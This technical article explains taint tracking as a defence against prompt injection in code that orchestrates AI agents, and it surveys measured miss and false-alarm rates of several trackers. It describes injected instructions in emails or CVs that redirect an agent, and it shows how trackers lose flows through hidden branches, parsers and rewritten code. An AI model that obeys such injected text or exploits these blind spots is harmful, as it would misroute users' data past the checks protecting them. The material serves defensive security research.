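# How much taint tracking misses in code that orchestrates AI agents

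## What taint tracking promises and what counts as a leak

Taint tracking is a computer security technique for following data through a program. Software labels data when it enters the program, for instance "untrusted" for text from the public web or "secret" for a password, and carries the label along as the program copies the data or computes with it. When labelled data reaches an operation where it could do harm, the software can raise an alert or refuse to run the operation. Dynamic taint tracking works while the program runs, so it covers only the paths taken in that run. Static taint tracking analyzes the code without running it.

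Taint tracking is well established. Perl has it built in, as Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues noted in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), and researchers have added it to Java, JavaScript, Python and mobile apps. More recently, developers have used it to protect AI agents, which handle text from strangers and have tools that can send mail or move money. A tracker can miss a flow that matters or report one that doesn't, and how often it does either depends a good deal on what counts as a flow.

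### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent adds tools, which are ordinary functions that read a mailbox, send a message or run a command, and a loop that connects them to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. The program keeps a conversation history, which begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer.

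OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a January 2026 post about the company's coding agent, describes the same loop as the core logic that orchestrates the user, the model and the tools. The general name for such logic is orchestration code, the ordinary program that calls models and tools, passes results between them and decides what runs next. It can be a bare loop or a longer script that sends one model's output to another and branches on the answer. The model only outputs requests for tool calls, and the orchestration code carries them out, so a check in that code can stop a call whatever the model has produced.

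Such a check is useful because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that a model reads in order to change what the model does. In an example from the news site The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve them for interview. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an AI office assistant to summarize recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

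The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and nothing in its design keeps them apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). The NCSC describes detecting injections, training models to favour real instructions and marking which text is data as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. It prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can persuade to misuse its powers. Taint tracking fits that view because it leaves the model as confusable as before. It records where each piece of text came from and limits what the orchestration code will do once untrusted text is involved.

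Developers can also limit the damage by having an isolated model, which cannot call tools, read the untrusted text. The orchestration code can restrict this model's output to a fixed form such as yes or no. An injected instruction may still change the answer, but it cannot produce an email address or a command.

### Sources, sinks and propagation rules

Someone has to specify a taint tracker's sources and sinks. A source is where untrusted or secret data enters, and a sink is an operation that such data must not reach or control. For agents, *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines both as tools. A source is any tool whose result may contain content an attacker controls, such as a web search, and a sink is any tool whose use may have an effect that matters for security, such as sending an email or executing code.

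Between source and sink lie all the operations that the program performs on the data, and each needs a propagation rule, a statement of how labels move from the operation's inputs to its outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mystra*, built a small language for writing such rules, and a few of theirs show the idea:

- The return value of an incoming web request is a source.
- The path argument of the function that opens a file is a sink.
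- Joining strings gives a labelled result if any of the parts has a label.
- Testing whether a string starts with a given prefix gives an unlabelled result.

With rules like these, their tracker can follow a real flaw in React Router, a widely used web library. The library used the value of an unsigned cookie as a file path, so an attacker could read arbitrary files by changing the cookie. The tracker labels the cookie's value and keeps the label through decoding and string handling, so it is still there when the program opens the file.

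Under the prefix rule, Zhang and colleagues clear the label because the test's result is a true-or-false value and contains none of the original text. That is reasonable if the worry is an attacker's text ending up in a file path. It is less reasonable if the program branches on the result, because an outsider's choice of first word then determines which branch runs, and the label has already been cleared by that point.

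A tracker's guarantee depends on its rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, if the rules account for every explicit dependency inside the operations that the tracker cannot look into, the tracker carries every explicit flow covered by its rules through to the sink. A wrong or missing rule voids this guarantee, and even with perfect rules it covers only explicit flows.

### Forty emails

For example, a company runs orchestration code on 40 incoming emails, and an isolated model answers whether each one is urgent. For each email, the code sets the recipient to an archive address, changes it to the on-call engineer's address if the answer is yes, and sends the subject line to that recipient.

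```python
ARCHIVE = "archive@example.com"
ON_CALL = "on-call@example.com"

def forward(email):
    urgent = ask_isolated_model(email.body)  # explicit flow: body -> urgent
    recipient = ARCHIVE
    if urgent:
        recipient = ON_CALL   # if this line runs: observable implicit flow
                              # if it does not run: hidden implicit flow
    send(to=recipient, text=email.subject)   # explicit flow: subject -> text

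for email in inbox:                          # 40 emails
    forward(email)
```

Every email is untrusted because anyone can write one. The policy allows an untrusted subject but not an untrusted recipient, the same split that Costa and colleagues suggest for a messaging tool. The program is meant to forward subject lines written by outsiders, but an untrusted recipient could let an outsider choose who gets the company's mail.

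An explicit flow happens when a program copies data to a new place or computes a new value from it. The subject line flows into the message this way, which the policy allows. The email's body also flows into `urgent` if the tracker treats the model call as a computation that passes its input's label to its output. How to label model output is a question that needs separate treatment.

An observable implicit flow happens when data influences a value because the program took a branch that depended on that data. For example, if the model answers yes, `recipient` becomes the on-call address. That address is a constant that the developer typed, so the program copies nothing from the email into `recipient`, but it assigns the address because of the email.

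A hidden implicit flow happens when data influences a value because the program did not take a branch. If the model answers no, no instruction that runs after the test changes `recipient`, so it keeps its earlier value. The email still determined where the message went, because a different email would have sent it elsewhere. An outsider may want a no as much as a yes, since a no sends the message to the archive instead of waking an engineer.

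These terms come from research on ordinary programs. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) explains them with a program that sets a flag if a password equals a particular guess, then sends the flag over the network. The receiver learns the password if the flag is true, and otherwise learns that the guess was wrong, which is also information about the password. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, 2017) uses a program with the same structure as the email code: it sets a default value, overwrites it if a condition holds, and then outputs the result.

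Cai and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, between content that appears in a tool call's arguments and content that only influences whether or how the agent makes the call. In one of their examples, an agent runs a tool if an email mentions "urgent". That branch happens inside the model, where no tracker can observe it, whereas the branch in the code above is an `if` statement visible in the source.

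### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

The policy that the recipient may not be untrusted has two readings. The narrow reading, roughly explicit secrecy, is that the address must not come from an email. The wide reading, non-interference, is that nothing in an email may affect the address.

Both conditions compare runs of the program, c. Let s and s′ be two starting states, each a full set of inputs. The notation s ≈ s′ means that they agree on everything trusted, so they may differ only in the contents of the 40 emails. Let out(c, s) be the list of recipients when c runs from s. The list excludes subject lines because the policy permits them to vary.

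Non-interference requires that untrusted inputs make no difference at all to the protected outputs:

> out(c, s) = out(c, s′) for every pair s ≈ s′.

Explicit secrecy asks the same of a simplified program. Take any run r of c, write down the assignments and outputs that it performed, in order, and throw away the branch tests. The result is a straight list of instructions, c_r. Explicit secrecy then requires:

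> for every run r of c, out(c_r, s) = out(c_r, s′) for every pair s ≈ s′.

Schoepe and colleagues, who introduced the condition, define it with a function that describes how each step changes the program's memory, rather than with a list of instructions, so that it also works for machine code. The two versions agree for a simple language like the one here. Their paper is about secrets and what an observer can learn from the outputs, hence the name, but they point out that the same mathematics covers untrusted data if you replace "secret" with "untrusted".

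For a single email, if the answer in a run is yes, the list of instructions sets `recipient` to the archive address, then sets it to the on-call address, and sends. If the answer is no, the list sets `recipient` to the archive address and sends. The first list sends to the on-call address and the second to the archive address, whatever the email contains. The same holds for 40 of these lists strung together, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy.

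The program fails non-interference. If two inboxes differ only in the first email, and one version gets a yes and the other a no, the lists of recipients differ in their first entry. An outsider who wrote all 40 emails, and could phrase each to get the answer they wanted, could pick any of 2^40 lists, about a trillion, even though every entry would still be one of two addresses the developer chose.

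Balliu and colleagues define an intermediate condition, called observable secrecy, that keeps the branch tests and deletes only the instructions in branches that the run skipped. The email program fails this condition because of the runs with a yes, although a run with a no passes when considered alone.

Explicit secrecy is sensitive to how someone writes the code. Suppose the developer replaces the `if` statement with a lookup:

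```python
recipient = {True: ON_CALL, False: ARCHIVE}[urgent]
```

The program behaves as before, but the lookup is now part of an assignment, so it remains in the simplified program. Its result depends on `urgent`, so the program violates explicit secrecy. Schoepe and colleagues raise the same difficulty for conditional expressions, which choose between two values inside a single assignment. Whoever defines explicit secrecy for a language has to decide which constructs count as data and which as control. Two programmers, or two models, could therefore write the same routing logic in different ways, with one version satisfying explicit secrecy and the other violating it.

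Non-interference is stronger than explicit secrecy in the sense that it covers all three kinds of flow, but a program can satisfy non-interference and still violate explicit secrecy. Suppose an email suggests an address, and the code uses the suggestion if it equals the archive address and otherwise uses the archive address. Every message goes to the archive, so non-interference holds. But one branch copies the address from the email, so explicit secrecy fails. Schoepe and colleagues prove the point with a program of this form. In the email version, a taint tracker would flag the message even though no outsider could redirect it.

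Costa and colleagues considered enforcing non-interference for agents and judged it too restrictive. In their setting, it would come close to forbidding any tool call that writes public data once the agent has read something secret. In the email program, the urgency of an email could never affect where the email goes, so there would be no point in asking whether it is urgent. Their system instead guarantees explicit secrecy, and they accept that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from it.

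### Counting misses and false alarms

A missed flow, or false negative, is a case where labelled data influences a sink and the tracker does not report it. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case where the tracker reports or blocks a flow that is absent, or harmless under the stated policy. Two ratios summarise them:

- Recall is the share of real flows that the tracker reports: true reports / (true reports + missed flows).
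- Precision is the share of reports that are real flows: true reports / (true reports + false alarms).

Whether a flow is harmless depends on the stated policy. Staicu and colleagues studied a library in which an untrusted query affects a branch, and the branch writes a constant. They argue that if the program later executed that constant as code, an alert would be a false alarm, because an attacker could influence only whether the code runs, not what it contains. Zhang and colleagues found a similar flow in two known JavaScript vulnerabilities, where untrusted data only selected which object the program would write a constant to. Their tracker flagged neither, and they counted both as misses because the attacks were real. Each judgement seems right under its own policy, so a recall figure means little unless the reader knows which policy was used.

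Readers of a recall figure also need to know what unit it counts. Suppose that 4 of the 40 emails get a yes and 36 get a no, and that the label survives the model call. We can count the assignments inside `forward` that spread untrusted influence, much as Staicu and colleagues count what they call micro flows. There are 80 of these, made up of 40 explicit ones into `urgent`, 4 observable implicit ones into `recipient` and 36 hidden ones. We can also count source-to-sink pairs, each consisting of an email and the recipient it influenced, which gives 40. Or we can count known vulnerabilities, which gives one, because an outsider's email can redirect a message. Under the strict policy that emails may not influence the choice of recipient, two trackers have the following recall.

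| What one counts | Total | Tracker for explicit flows only | Tracker that adds observable implicit flows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program operations | 80 | 40 (50%) | 44 (55%) |
| Source-to-sink pairs | 40 | 0 (0%) | 4 (10%) |
| Known vulnerabilities | 1 | 0 (0%) | 1 (100%) |

The tracker in the last column has a recall of 55%, 10% or 100% on the same run of the same program, depending on what counts as a leak. All three figures are correct. The 100% figure is the relevant one for a developer looking for bugs, because a single alert is enough to find the faulty line. For someone who wants to block bad messages as they go out, it is the 10%.

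Real studies differ in this way. Staicu and colleagues merge source-to-sink flows that pass through the same code locations, because a human analyst would inspect them as one warning. One of their 56 programs contains a genuine vulnerability but no micro flows, because the untrusted data goes straight into the sink. Zhang and colleagues count known vulnerabilities, and their tracker found 471 of 493, or 95.5%. They count a vulnerability as detected when the published exploit triggers an alert at some dangerous operation along its path, which is occasionally not the operation the benchmark lists. This rate measures how well the tracker detects flaws people had already found and written up, which are a different population from the flows in an unexamined program.

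False-alarm rates have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues replayed exploits against 141 packages whose maintainers had fixed the flaw, and got no alerts. On one run of n8n, a large workflow platform, the same tracker raised five alerts, two of them false. These results do not conflict, because the first is a rate per clean run and the second is a rate per alert. But a reader who saw only "zero false positives" would not expect the false alerts on n8n.

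Cai and colleagues count whole scenarios. In half of the 400 scenarios in their agent benchmark, untrusted data reaches or influences a sink. A report is correct if such a flow exists, even if the resulting action does no harm. Precision would be lower if these flows were rarer. For a tracker that flags 90% of scenarios with a flow and 5% of those without one, about 95% of reports would be correct if half of all scenarios had a flow, compared with about 15% if one in a hundred did.

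## Reading the error rates measured in real programs

The most detailed recent figures for a dynamic taint tracker come from a July 2026 evaluation of Shar, which Zhang and colleagues built on their Mystra rule language. Shar detected 95.5% of the known JavaScript vulnerabilities in the test. That recall figure is sound for what it measures, but most of the packages used to measure it are small and old, and the false-alarm figure comes from a much easier test than normal use. All the programs in this section are ordinary software. A few are AI tools, but their flaws are in conventional code rather than in anything a language model did.

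### What Shar caught and missed

Most of the evaluation uses SecBench.js, a collection of 600 known vulnerabilities in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Bhuiyan, Parthasarathy and colleagues built it from public security advisories and describe it in *An Executable Security Benchmark Suite for Server-Side JavaScript* (2023). They paired each vulnerability with a short program that attacks the package (an exploit) and an automatic check that the attack worked. For command injection, the exploit tries to create a file with an unusual name, and the check looks for that file.

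Zhang and colleagues used four of the benchmark's five vulnerability classes and dropped ten cases that no longer ran, leaving 493 cases. They also ran an older tracker, NodeMedic-FINE, on the two classes it supports.

| Class | What the attacker's input does | Shar | NodeMedic-FINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | Runs as program code | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Command injection | Runs as an operating system command | 93 of 96 (96.9%) | 68 of 96 (70.8%) |
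| Path traversal | Leads the program to a file it should not touch | 167 of 167 (100%) | not supported |
| Prototype pollution | Changes a template from which other objects inherit | 172 of 190 (90.5%) | not supported |

Eighteen of Shar's 22 misses are prototype pollution. In 16 of these, the package splits a labelled compound value into separate keys before it writes to the prototype, and the keys lose the label. Zhang and colleagues say that all trackers for explicit flows share this weakness. Labelling text character by character would fix it, but would require extra work for each JavaScript engine. In the other two cases, described earlier, untrusted data only selects the object that the program writes to.

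The remaining four misses are injection flaws. Shar caught two of them only on some runs, depending on the timing of asynchronous operations. It missed the other two because it lost the label inside a parser that turns text into a syntax tree.

These causes are more useful than the overall rate to someone protecting orchestration code. Such code constantly takes structured data apart and builds new requests from the pieces. Shar has a rule for the standard JSON parser, so data parsed that way keeps its labels, but a package that splits data with its own code can lose them. The two timing cases also look more serious if the aim is to block attacks rather than find bugs, because an attacker who fails once can try again.

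### The comparison with NodeMedic-FINE

NodeMedic-FINE adds tracking code to a package's source before the package runs, whereas Shar observes operations from inside the JavaScript engine. Of the 136 code and command injection cases, Shar caught 132 (97.1%) and NodeMedic-FINE caught 87 (64.0%). Both tools caught 86 of the cases, Shar alone caught 46, NodeMedic-FINE alone caught one, and neither caught the other three.

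In 28 of the 46 cases that only Shar caught, NodeMedic-FINE lost the label before the sink. In the other 18, its rewriting step could not process the package. An operator would worry more about the 28, because a run that loses the label looks the same as a clean one, whereas the operator can list the packages that the tool cannot process. Without the 18 packages it could not process, NodeMedic-FINE caught 87 of 118, or 74%.

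Zhang and colleagues made Shar and had to adapt the exploits to NodeMedic-FINE. They also ran only NodeMedic-FINE's tracking stage, without the later stages that search for inputs and build exploits. A team that knew NodeMedic-FINE better might have got more than 64% out of it. It is still hard to doubt that Shar did better on these exploits, because the tools disagreed on 47 cases and Shar was right in 46 of them. Dynamic taint tracking therefore has no single miss rate, even for one language and one set of attacks, and you can infer little about one tool from another tool's rate.

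Zhang and colleagues also ran Shar on 20 of the 21 packages in an older benchmark from the NodeMedic project. The other package was no longer in the public registry. Shar caught all 17 vulnerabilities and raised no alerts on the three clean packages.

### How much of this could be luck

A rate based on a few hundred cases, or on 19, would have come out differently with a different draw of cases. The Wilson score interval is a standard way to put a range on a proportion. Let p be the observed rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The ends of the interval are:

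> (p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The better-known formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of zero width when a tool catches everything or raises no alarms, so it would be misleading here. Applied to the counts from Zhang and colleagues, the Wilson formula gives these ranges:

| Measurement | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shar, all four classes | 471 of 493 | 95.5% | 93.3% to 97.0% |
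| Shar, code injection | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87.1% to 99.6% |
| Shar, command injection | 93 of 96 | 96.9% | 91.2% to 98.9% |
| Shar, path traversal | 167 of 167 | 100% | 97.8% to 100% |
| Shar, prototype pollution | 172 of 190 | 90.5% | 85.5% to 93.9% |
| Shar, both kinds of injection | 132 of 136 | 97.1% | 92.7% to 98.9% |
| NodeMedic-FINE, both kinds of injection | 87 of 136 | 64.0% | 55.6% to 71.6% |
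| Shar, recent vulnerabilities | 17 of 19 | 89.5% | 68.6% to 97.1% |
| Shar, alerts on patched packages | 0 of 141 | 0% | 0% to 2.7% |

Shar does seem to be weaker on prototype pollution than on path traversal, since those two ranges are well apart. Forty cases are too few to rank code injection against the other classes.

These intervals treat the cases as independent random draws from the population the reader cares about. In practice, packages share code and coding habits, and nobody drew them at random, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

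### Nineteen recent vulnerabilities

SecBench.js covers vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2022, and many of its packages are a single small file. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and add 19 vulnerabilities from 2024 to 2026, mostly in larger applications. Seven are in AI tools. Flowise (a visual builder for language-model workflows) and Open WebUI (a chat interface) have two each. DB-GPT (which connects models to databases), crawl4ai (which collects web pages for models) and Astrbot (a chatbot platform) have one each.

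Shar fully detected 17 of the 19, meaning it raised an alert at the operation that did the main damage. It partly detected the other two, in Astrbot and the workflow platform n8n, where the attacker's data went into storage and lost its label before the program read it back.

The 19 cases are good evidence that the method can work outside toy packages. In PsiTransfer, a file-sharing application, Shar's record of the flow from source to sink has 258 nodes, and one such success is enough to show this. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often the method works, because a tracker that caught only 75% of such flaws would still catch at least 17 of 19 about one time in nine. Zhang and colleagues also picked the cases by hand, and the interval doesn't account for how they picked them.

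Much orchestration code is written in Python, but only four of the 19 cases ran in it. Shar fully detected three of the four. The interval for that detection rate is 30% to 95%, so Shar's recall on Python code is still very uncertain.

The set includes AI tools, which makes it look closer to agent software than it is. The flaws in these tools are familiar from web software, where outside data reaches a file path, a database query, a web page or a function that runs code. Catching them is worthwhile for anyone who runs the tools, but it does not test whether a taint label survives when a model reads untrusted text and writes something new.

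### What happens in larger packages

In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger sample of recent flaws, consisting of 1,616 advisories for Node.js packages up to mid-2026, each with at least one working exploit. Where no public exploit existed, a language model wrote a candidate. They ran their own dynamic taint tracker on every exploit to see whether the tracker could follow the attacker's data from source to sink.

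It could do so for 1,240 of the 1,616 (77%, with an interval of 75% to 79%). The rate was 86% for prototype pollution, 77% for both path traversal and command injection, and 50% for code injection. Afonso and colleagues inspected 30 of the failures by hand and found no invalid exploits. In 16 cases the analysis ran out of time, in seven the sink was inside compiled code that the tracker could not observe, and in three the tracker crashed. In three more the advisory listed the wrong class, and in one the sink was missing from the tracker's list.

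These results come from a different tracker, built to check exploits for a benchmark, so they do not contradict Shar's 95.5%. They do suggest which problems grow with program size. Shar's misses came mostly from labels that disappeared during processing, while most of the failures here happened because the tracker did not finish running, or did not cover the relevant code at all, in big programs with many dependencies.

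Vulnerable packages have grown a lot since SecBench.js ended. Afonso and colleagues found that the median vulnerable package had roughly 250 lines of code in 2021–2022 and 6,100 in 2026, counting each package once in the 2026 figure. The median exploit ran 18 to 21 distinct lines of package code in the earlier period and 63 in 2026, or 47 if each package counts only once. Each extra operation is another chance to lose a label. Afonso and colleagues plan to run existing analysis tools on x.js, and the results would be a much better guide to recall on current software than any figure from SecBench.js.

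### No alarms on 141 patched packages

To test precision, Zhang and colleagues replayed SecBench.js exploits on 141 fixed packages and got no alerts. Bhuiyan and colleagues had included fixed versions in the benchmark for this purpose. The test rules out a tracker that raises an alert whenever a familiar attack string appears.

The test is easy in other ways too. Many fixes reject bad input early, so the program stops before it reaches the sink. Even a tracker that labelled every value in the program would report nothing on such a fix. A fix that cleans the input and then uses it is harder, because the tracker has to recognise the cleaning. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 141 were of this kind. The cases are also unevenly spread across classes, with 87 of prototype pollution and nine of path traversal.

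Another difficulty is that some patches do not work. Afonso and colleagues note that SecBench.js took its patched versions from advisories without testing them. When they tested 947 patches for x.js, 41 would not install or had disappeared, and 94 of the remaining 906 did not stop the exploit. If the packages that Zhang and colleagues used had the same failure rate of about 10%, about 14 or 15 of them would still have been open to attack, and a perfect tracker would have raised alerts on those. The patches in this group may have been better than average, or Shar may have missed a few attacks that still worked, but the published counts don't show which.

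A patch that blocks the original exploit may still leave the package vulnerable. Bhuiyan and colleagues give the example of Convict, which had blocked the dangerous key `__proto__`, but an attacker could reach the same object by writing `constructor.prototype` instead. Replaying the old exploit on such a package correctly produces no alert, even though the package is still vulnerable.

The larger problem for someone running an agent is that most runs involve no attack. The false alarms that cost money come from legitimate work, such as a customer's text that ends up, as intended, in a report or a database, and replayed attacks on fixed code include no such work. Even if those replays were a fair sample of normal runs, the upper end of the interval, 2.7%, would allow 27 false alarms a day in a system that does 1,000 runs a day. The n8n run mentioned earlier, with two false alerts out of five,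 suggests a higher rate but is far too small to estimate one, since its interval runs from 12% to 77%.

In *Study of JavaScript Static Analysis Tools for Vulnerability Detection in Node.js Packages*, Brito, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) ran nine static tools on packages with 957 known vulnerabilities. The best three tools together found up to 57.6% of them, at a precision of 0.11%, or roughly 900 wrong reports for each right one. Static tools tend to report more than dynamic ones because they consider paths that no run takes. But the tests also differed, since the static tools had to analyze whole packages, while Shar only had to report nothing during one short run of each.

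### Earlier measurements

Figures as detailed as Shar's are fairly new. In the doctoral thesis *On Efficiency and Accuracy of Data Flow Tracking Systems*, Jee (2016) complained that researchers measured the speed of their trackers carefully but hardly ever measured accuracy. All nine published trackers that Jee surveyed came with performance tests, but seven had no general test of accuracy, and the other two had one only on toy programs. Jee attributed this to the lack of an established method for measuring accuracy. Counting errors requires knowing the true flows, which nobody knows for a real application.

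Jee's tool, TaintMark, infers flows from outside the application. It runs the application with one value of a secret, such as a GPS position, and then with another. If an output changes but has no label, TaintMark reports a likely miss. If an output has a label but stays the same, it reports a likely false alarm. Applications also send timestamps and random identifiers that change between runs, so TaintMark repeats the run ten times for each value and ignores the parts of the output that vary while the secret stays the same.

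Jee tried this on TaintDroid, a well-known tracker for Android, with ten real apps running on tablets. TaintMark reported 170 suspected false alarms and 124 suspected misses. Jee then went through them by hand:

| Jee's verdict | Suspected false alarms | Suspected misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct report | 109 | 11 |
| Incorrect report | 24 | 11 |
| Could not decide | 37 | 10 |
| Output had no counterpart in the other runs | – | 92 |

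These results don't give a reliable error rate, because 101 of the 109 confirmed false alarms were in a single app, Spotify, and the method could not properly compare the largest group of suspected misses. But Jee was able to identify causes of the errors. TaintDroid kept one label for a whole array, so if one element was secret, all the others were labelled secret too. With a version that labelled each element separately and also tracked messages between apps in finer detail, suspected false alarms fell from 170 to 8, but suspected misses rose from 124 to 244. A plausible explanation is that the coarse labels had been hiding misses by labelling the right outputs for the wrong reason.

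Jee also found a kind of false alarm that a short test cannot reveal. Under the same script, the BBC news app produced no labelled outputs on a freshly reset tablet but tens of thousands on one that other apps had been using. TaintDroid kept one label per file, so once a settings file had picked up a label, everything that read the settings became labelled too. The 141 patched-package runs were short and each covered a single package, so they would not have exposed this problem. An agent with a long-lived memory or a shared workspace looks more like the used tablet.

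*Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared three trackers on four small compiled programs, chosen because the researchers could work out the true flows by static analysis and manual inspection. On average, Triton caught 78% of the flows, libdft (which Jee had helped to write) 70.9%, and DFSan 69%. The researchers were promoting their own neural-network method, which caught 98.7%, so they had some interest in the older tools doing badly.

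Detection rates varied widely between programs, which the averages don't show. Libdft caught about 90% of flows in the compression library zlib but 37% in a small program that reads executable files. That program passed most of its values through one machine instruction for which libdft had no rule. Triton's rate ranged from 45% to nearly 100%. Putting the four programs' total of 73,645 flows into the Wilson formula would give far too narrow an interval, because one missing rule can affect thousands of flows at once. For predicting results on a fifth program, the sample size is closer to four.

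### Flaws that nobody has found

Even a large and careful benchmark of known vulnerabilities contains only flaws that someone found, reported and managed to reproduce. Let k be the share of all real flaws that people have found so far. A tracker's recall over all real flaws is then:

> R = k · R(known) + (1 − k) · R(unknown)

Zhang and colleagues measured R(known). Nobody knows k or R(unknown) for JavaScript packages. If people have found half of the flaws, Shar's recall over all of them could be anywhere from 48%, if it catches none of the rest, to 98%, if it catches all of the rest. Both extremes are unlikely, but adding more known vulnerabilities to the benchmark would not narrow the range.

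R(unknown) is probably lower than R(known). Researchers use automated tools, including taint trackers, to find many flaws, so a flow that trackers tend to lose is less likely to end up in an advisory. This effect is built into x.js. Afonso and colleagues call 1,159 of its 1,616 advisories fully validated, a status that requires their own tracker to have seen the flow. A score of 95% on those 1,159 would mainly show that a new tracker can follow flows another tracker has already followed.

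The rules for admitting cases also favour simple flaws. Bhuiyan and colleagues left out vulnerabilities that they could not install or reproduce, or that did not run on their system. Afonso and colleagues left out 122 of the 1,738 they collected, and 74 of those were in packages whose unsafe output does no harm until another program uses it. For example, shell-quote turns a list of arguments into text for a command line. It mishandled some characters, so an attacker could insert a command, but the package itself never runs the text. Orchestration code is often that other program, because it passes one component's output to the next. Benchmarks of single packages therefore leave out a type of flaw that matters a good deal in orchestration code.

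The lists are also incomplete. In *SecBench.js*, Bhuiyan, Parthasarathy and colleagues built on their benchmark to find 20 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported and 168 vulnerable package versions that advisories had mislabelled. Which flaws get listed depends partly on where people look. OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, accounts for 56 of the 2026 advisories in x.js, and in 50 of those the maintainers had already patched the same class of flaw in OpenClaw. Afonso and colleagues suggest closer scrutiny of popular packages as one possible reason for such clusters. A less popular agent may have no advisories because fewer people have looked for flaws in it.

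Studies that do not start from advisories also have to choose their programs, and Staicu and colleagues say their 56 programs are not a representative sample.

One way around the problem is to plant flaws on purpose. Jee tested IntFlow, a static tool that follows data through C programs to find dangerous arithmetic errors, on seven open-source programs that MITRE, an American research organisation, had modified for testing. IntFlow caught 429 of the 541 flaws (79.3%). It also caught all four of the known vulnerabilities that Jee tried, which is compatible with the lower figure because a tool that catches 79% of flaws will catch four out of four about 40% of the time. Planting flaws gives the tester a complete list of what there is to find, but the list includes only the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant.

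## Deciding whether to track branches in ordinary code

Shar, like most taint trackers in everyday use, follows only explicit flows. Tracking branches as well lets a tracker find flows such as the choice of recipient in the email program, but it also labels more data, raises more false alarms and runs more slowly. Studies of ordinary programs suggest that explicit tracking is usually enough to stop an outsider's text from running as code. It does much less to protect decisions, such as who receives a message or who may log in.

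### One email under four rules

Staicu and colleagues compare four rules for how a tracker should handle a branch. Three of them use a program-counter label, which is the label of the conditions that led execution to its current point. In the email program, this label becomes "untrusted" when execution enters the `if urgent` block and returns to "trusted" when execution leaves it.

- **Explicit flows only:** a variable gets a label only from the data that the program writes to it.
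- **Observable tracking:** a variable also gets the program-counter label whenever the program writes to it inside a branch.
- **No-sensitive-upgrade:** the run stops if the program tries to write to an unlabelled variable inside a branch that depends on labelled data.
- **Permissive-upgrade:** the write goes ahead, but the tracker marks the variable as partially leaked and stops the run if the program uses it after the branch.

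The fourth rule, from Austin and Flanagan's *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), is meant to avoid stopping at every such write. A partially leaked variable depends on labelled data but has a label only in some runs, according to whether the program took the branch.

Assume again that the label survives the model call, and that the policy forbids an untrusted recipient.

| Rule | The model answers yes | The model answers no |
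| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit flows only | `recipient` has no label, and the message goes to the engineer (missed flow) | `recipient` has no label, and the message goes to the archive (missed flow) |
| Observable tracking | `recipient` gets a label, and the tracker refuses the `send` | `recipient` has no label, and the message goes to the archive (missed flow) |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | The run stops at the assignment | The message goes to the archive, with no alarm |
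| Permissive-upgrade | `recipient` becomes partially leaked, and the run stops at the `send` | The message goes to the archive, with no alarm |

None of the rules raises an alarm when the answer is no, but it would be a little misleading to call this a miss for the two upgrade rules. They stop every run in which the answer is yes, so every message that is sent goes to the archive, whatever the emails contain. An outsider can still make a run stop, but the kind of non-interference these rules enforce allows this. That could matter in practice, because if the tracker shuts down the whole program, one urgent email blocks all the emails behind it in the inbox.

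Observable tracking happens to give the same protection here, because it refuses every message to the engineer. But suppose the developer had written the routing with an extra flag:

```python
quiet = True
recipient = ON_CALL
if urgent:
    quiet = False
if quiet:
    recipient = ARCHIVE
send(to=recipient, text=email.subject)
```

If the answer is yes, `quiet` becomes false and gets a label. The program then skips the second branch, so `recipient` keeps its initial on-call address, without a label. If the answer is no, the program skips the first branch, so `quiet` stays true and unlabelled. Observable tracking then treats the second branch as trusted, and `recipient` gets the archive address, also without a label. The email determines where the message goes in both cases, but observable tracking does not detect this. Both upgrade rules would stop the run if the answer is yes, one when the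 program writes to `quiet` and the other when it tests `quiet`.

The upgrade rules differ when a branch writes something that the program never uses again. If the `if urgent` block also set a status variable that nothing reads, no-sensitive-upgrade would stop the run at that write, while permissive-upgrade would let the run continue.

Developers can avoid these early stops by adding an upgrade statement, which labels a variable whichever way the branch goes. With one for `recipient`, the email program would always reach `send`, where the tracker would block all 40 messages. That is the correct result under non-interference, since every recipient depends on an email. To send any of them, the developer has to add an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat the choice of address as trusted from then on.

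### Fifty-six JavaScript programs

To find out which of these flows matter in real code, Staicu and colleagues took 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems and wrote a policy for each. The programs range from tens of lines to tens of thousands.

| Programs | Number | Problem | Flows a tracker must follow to find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node.js code with injection flaws | 19 | An outsider's text runs as code or as a command | Explicit |
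| Node.js code with slow regular expressions | 20 | An outsider's text ties up the server | Explicit |
| Node.js code with buffer flaws | 7 | The program exposes old contents of memory | Explicit |
| Browser scripts for fingerprinting and history sniffing | 10 | The script identifies a device or learns about its user | Observable implicit |

They ran each program on inputs that triggered the attack and on others that exercised more of the code. Their tracker used the permissive-upgrade rule but kept going where the rule would have stopped the run, so that it could count every flow. To find hidden flows, their tool added an upgrade statement wherever the program used a partially leaked value, then reran the tests, repeating this until no more upgrades were needed.

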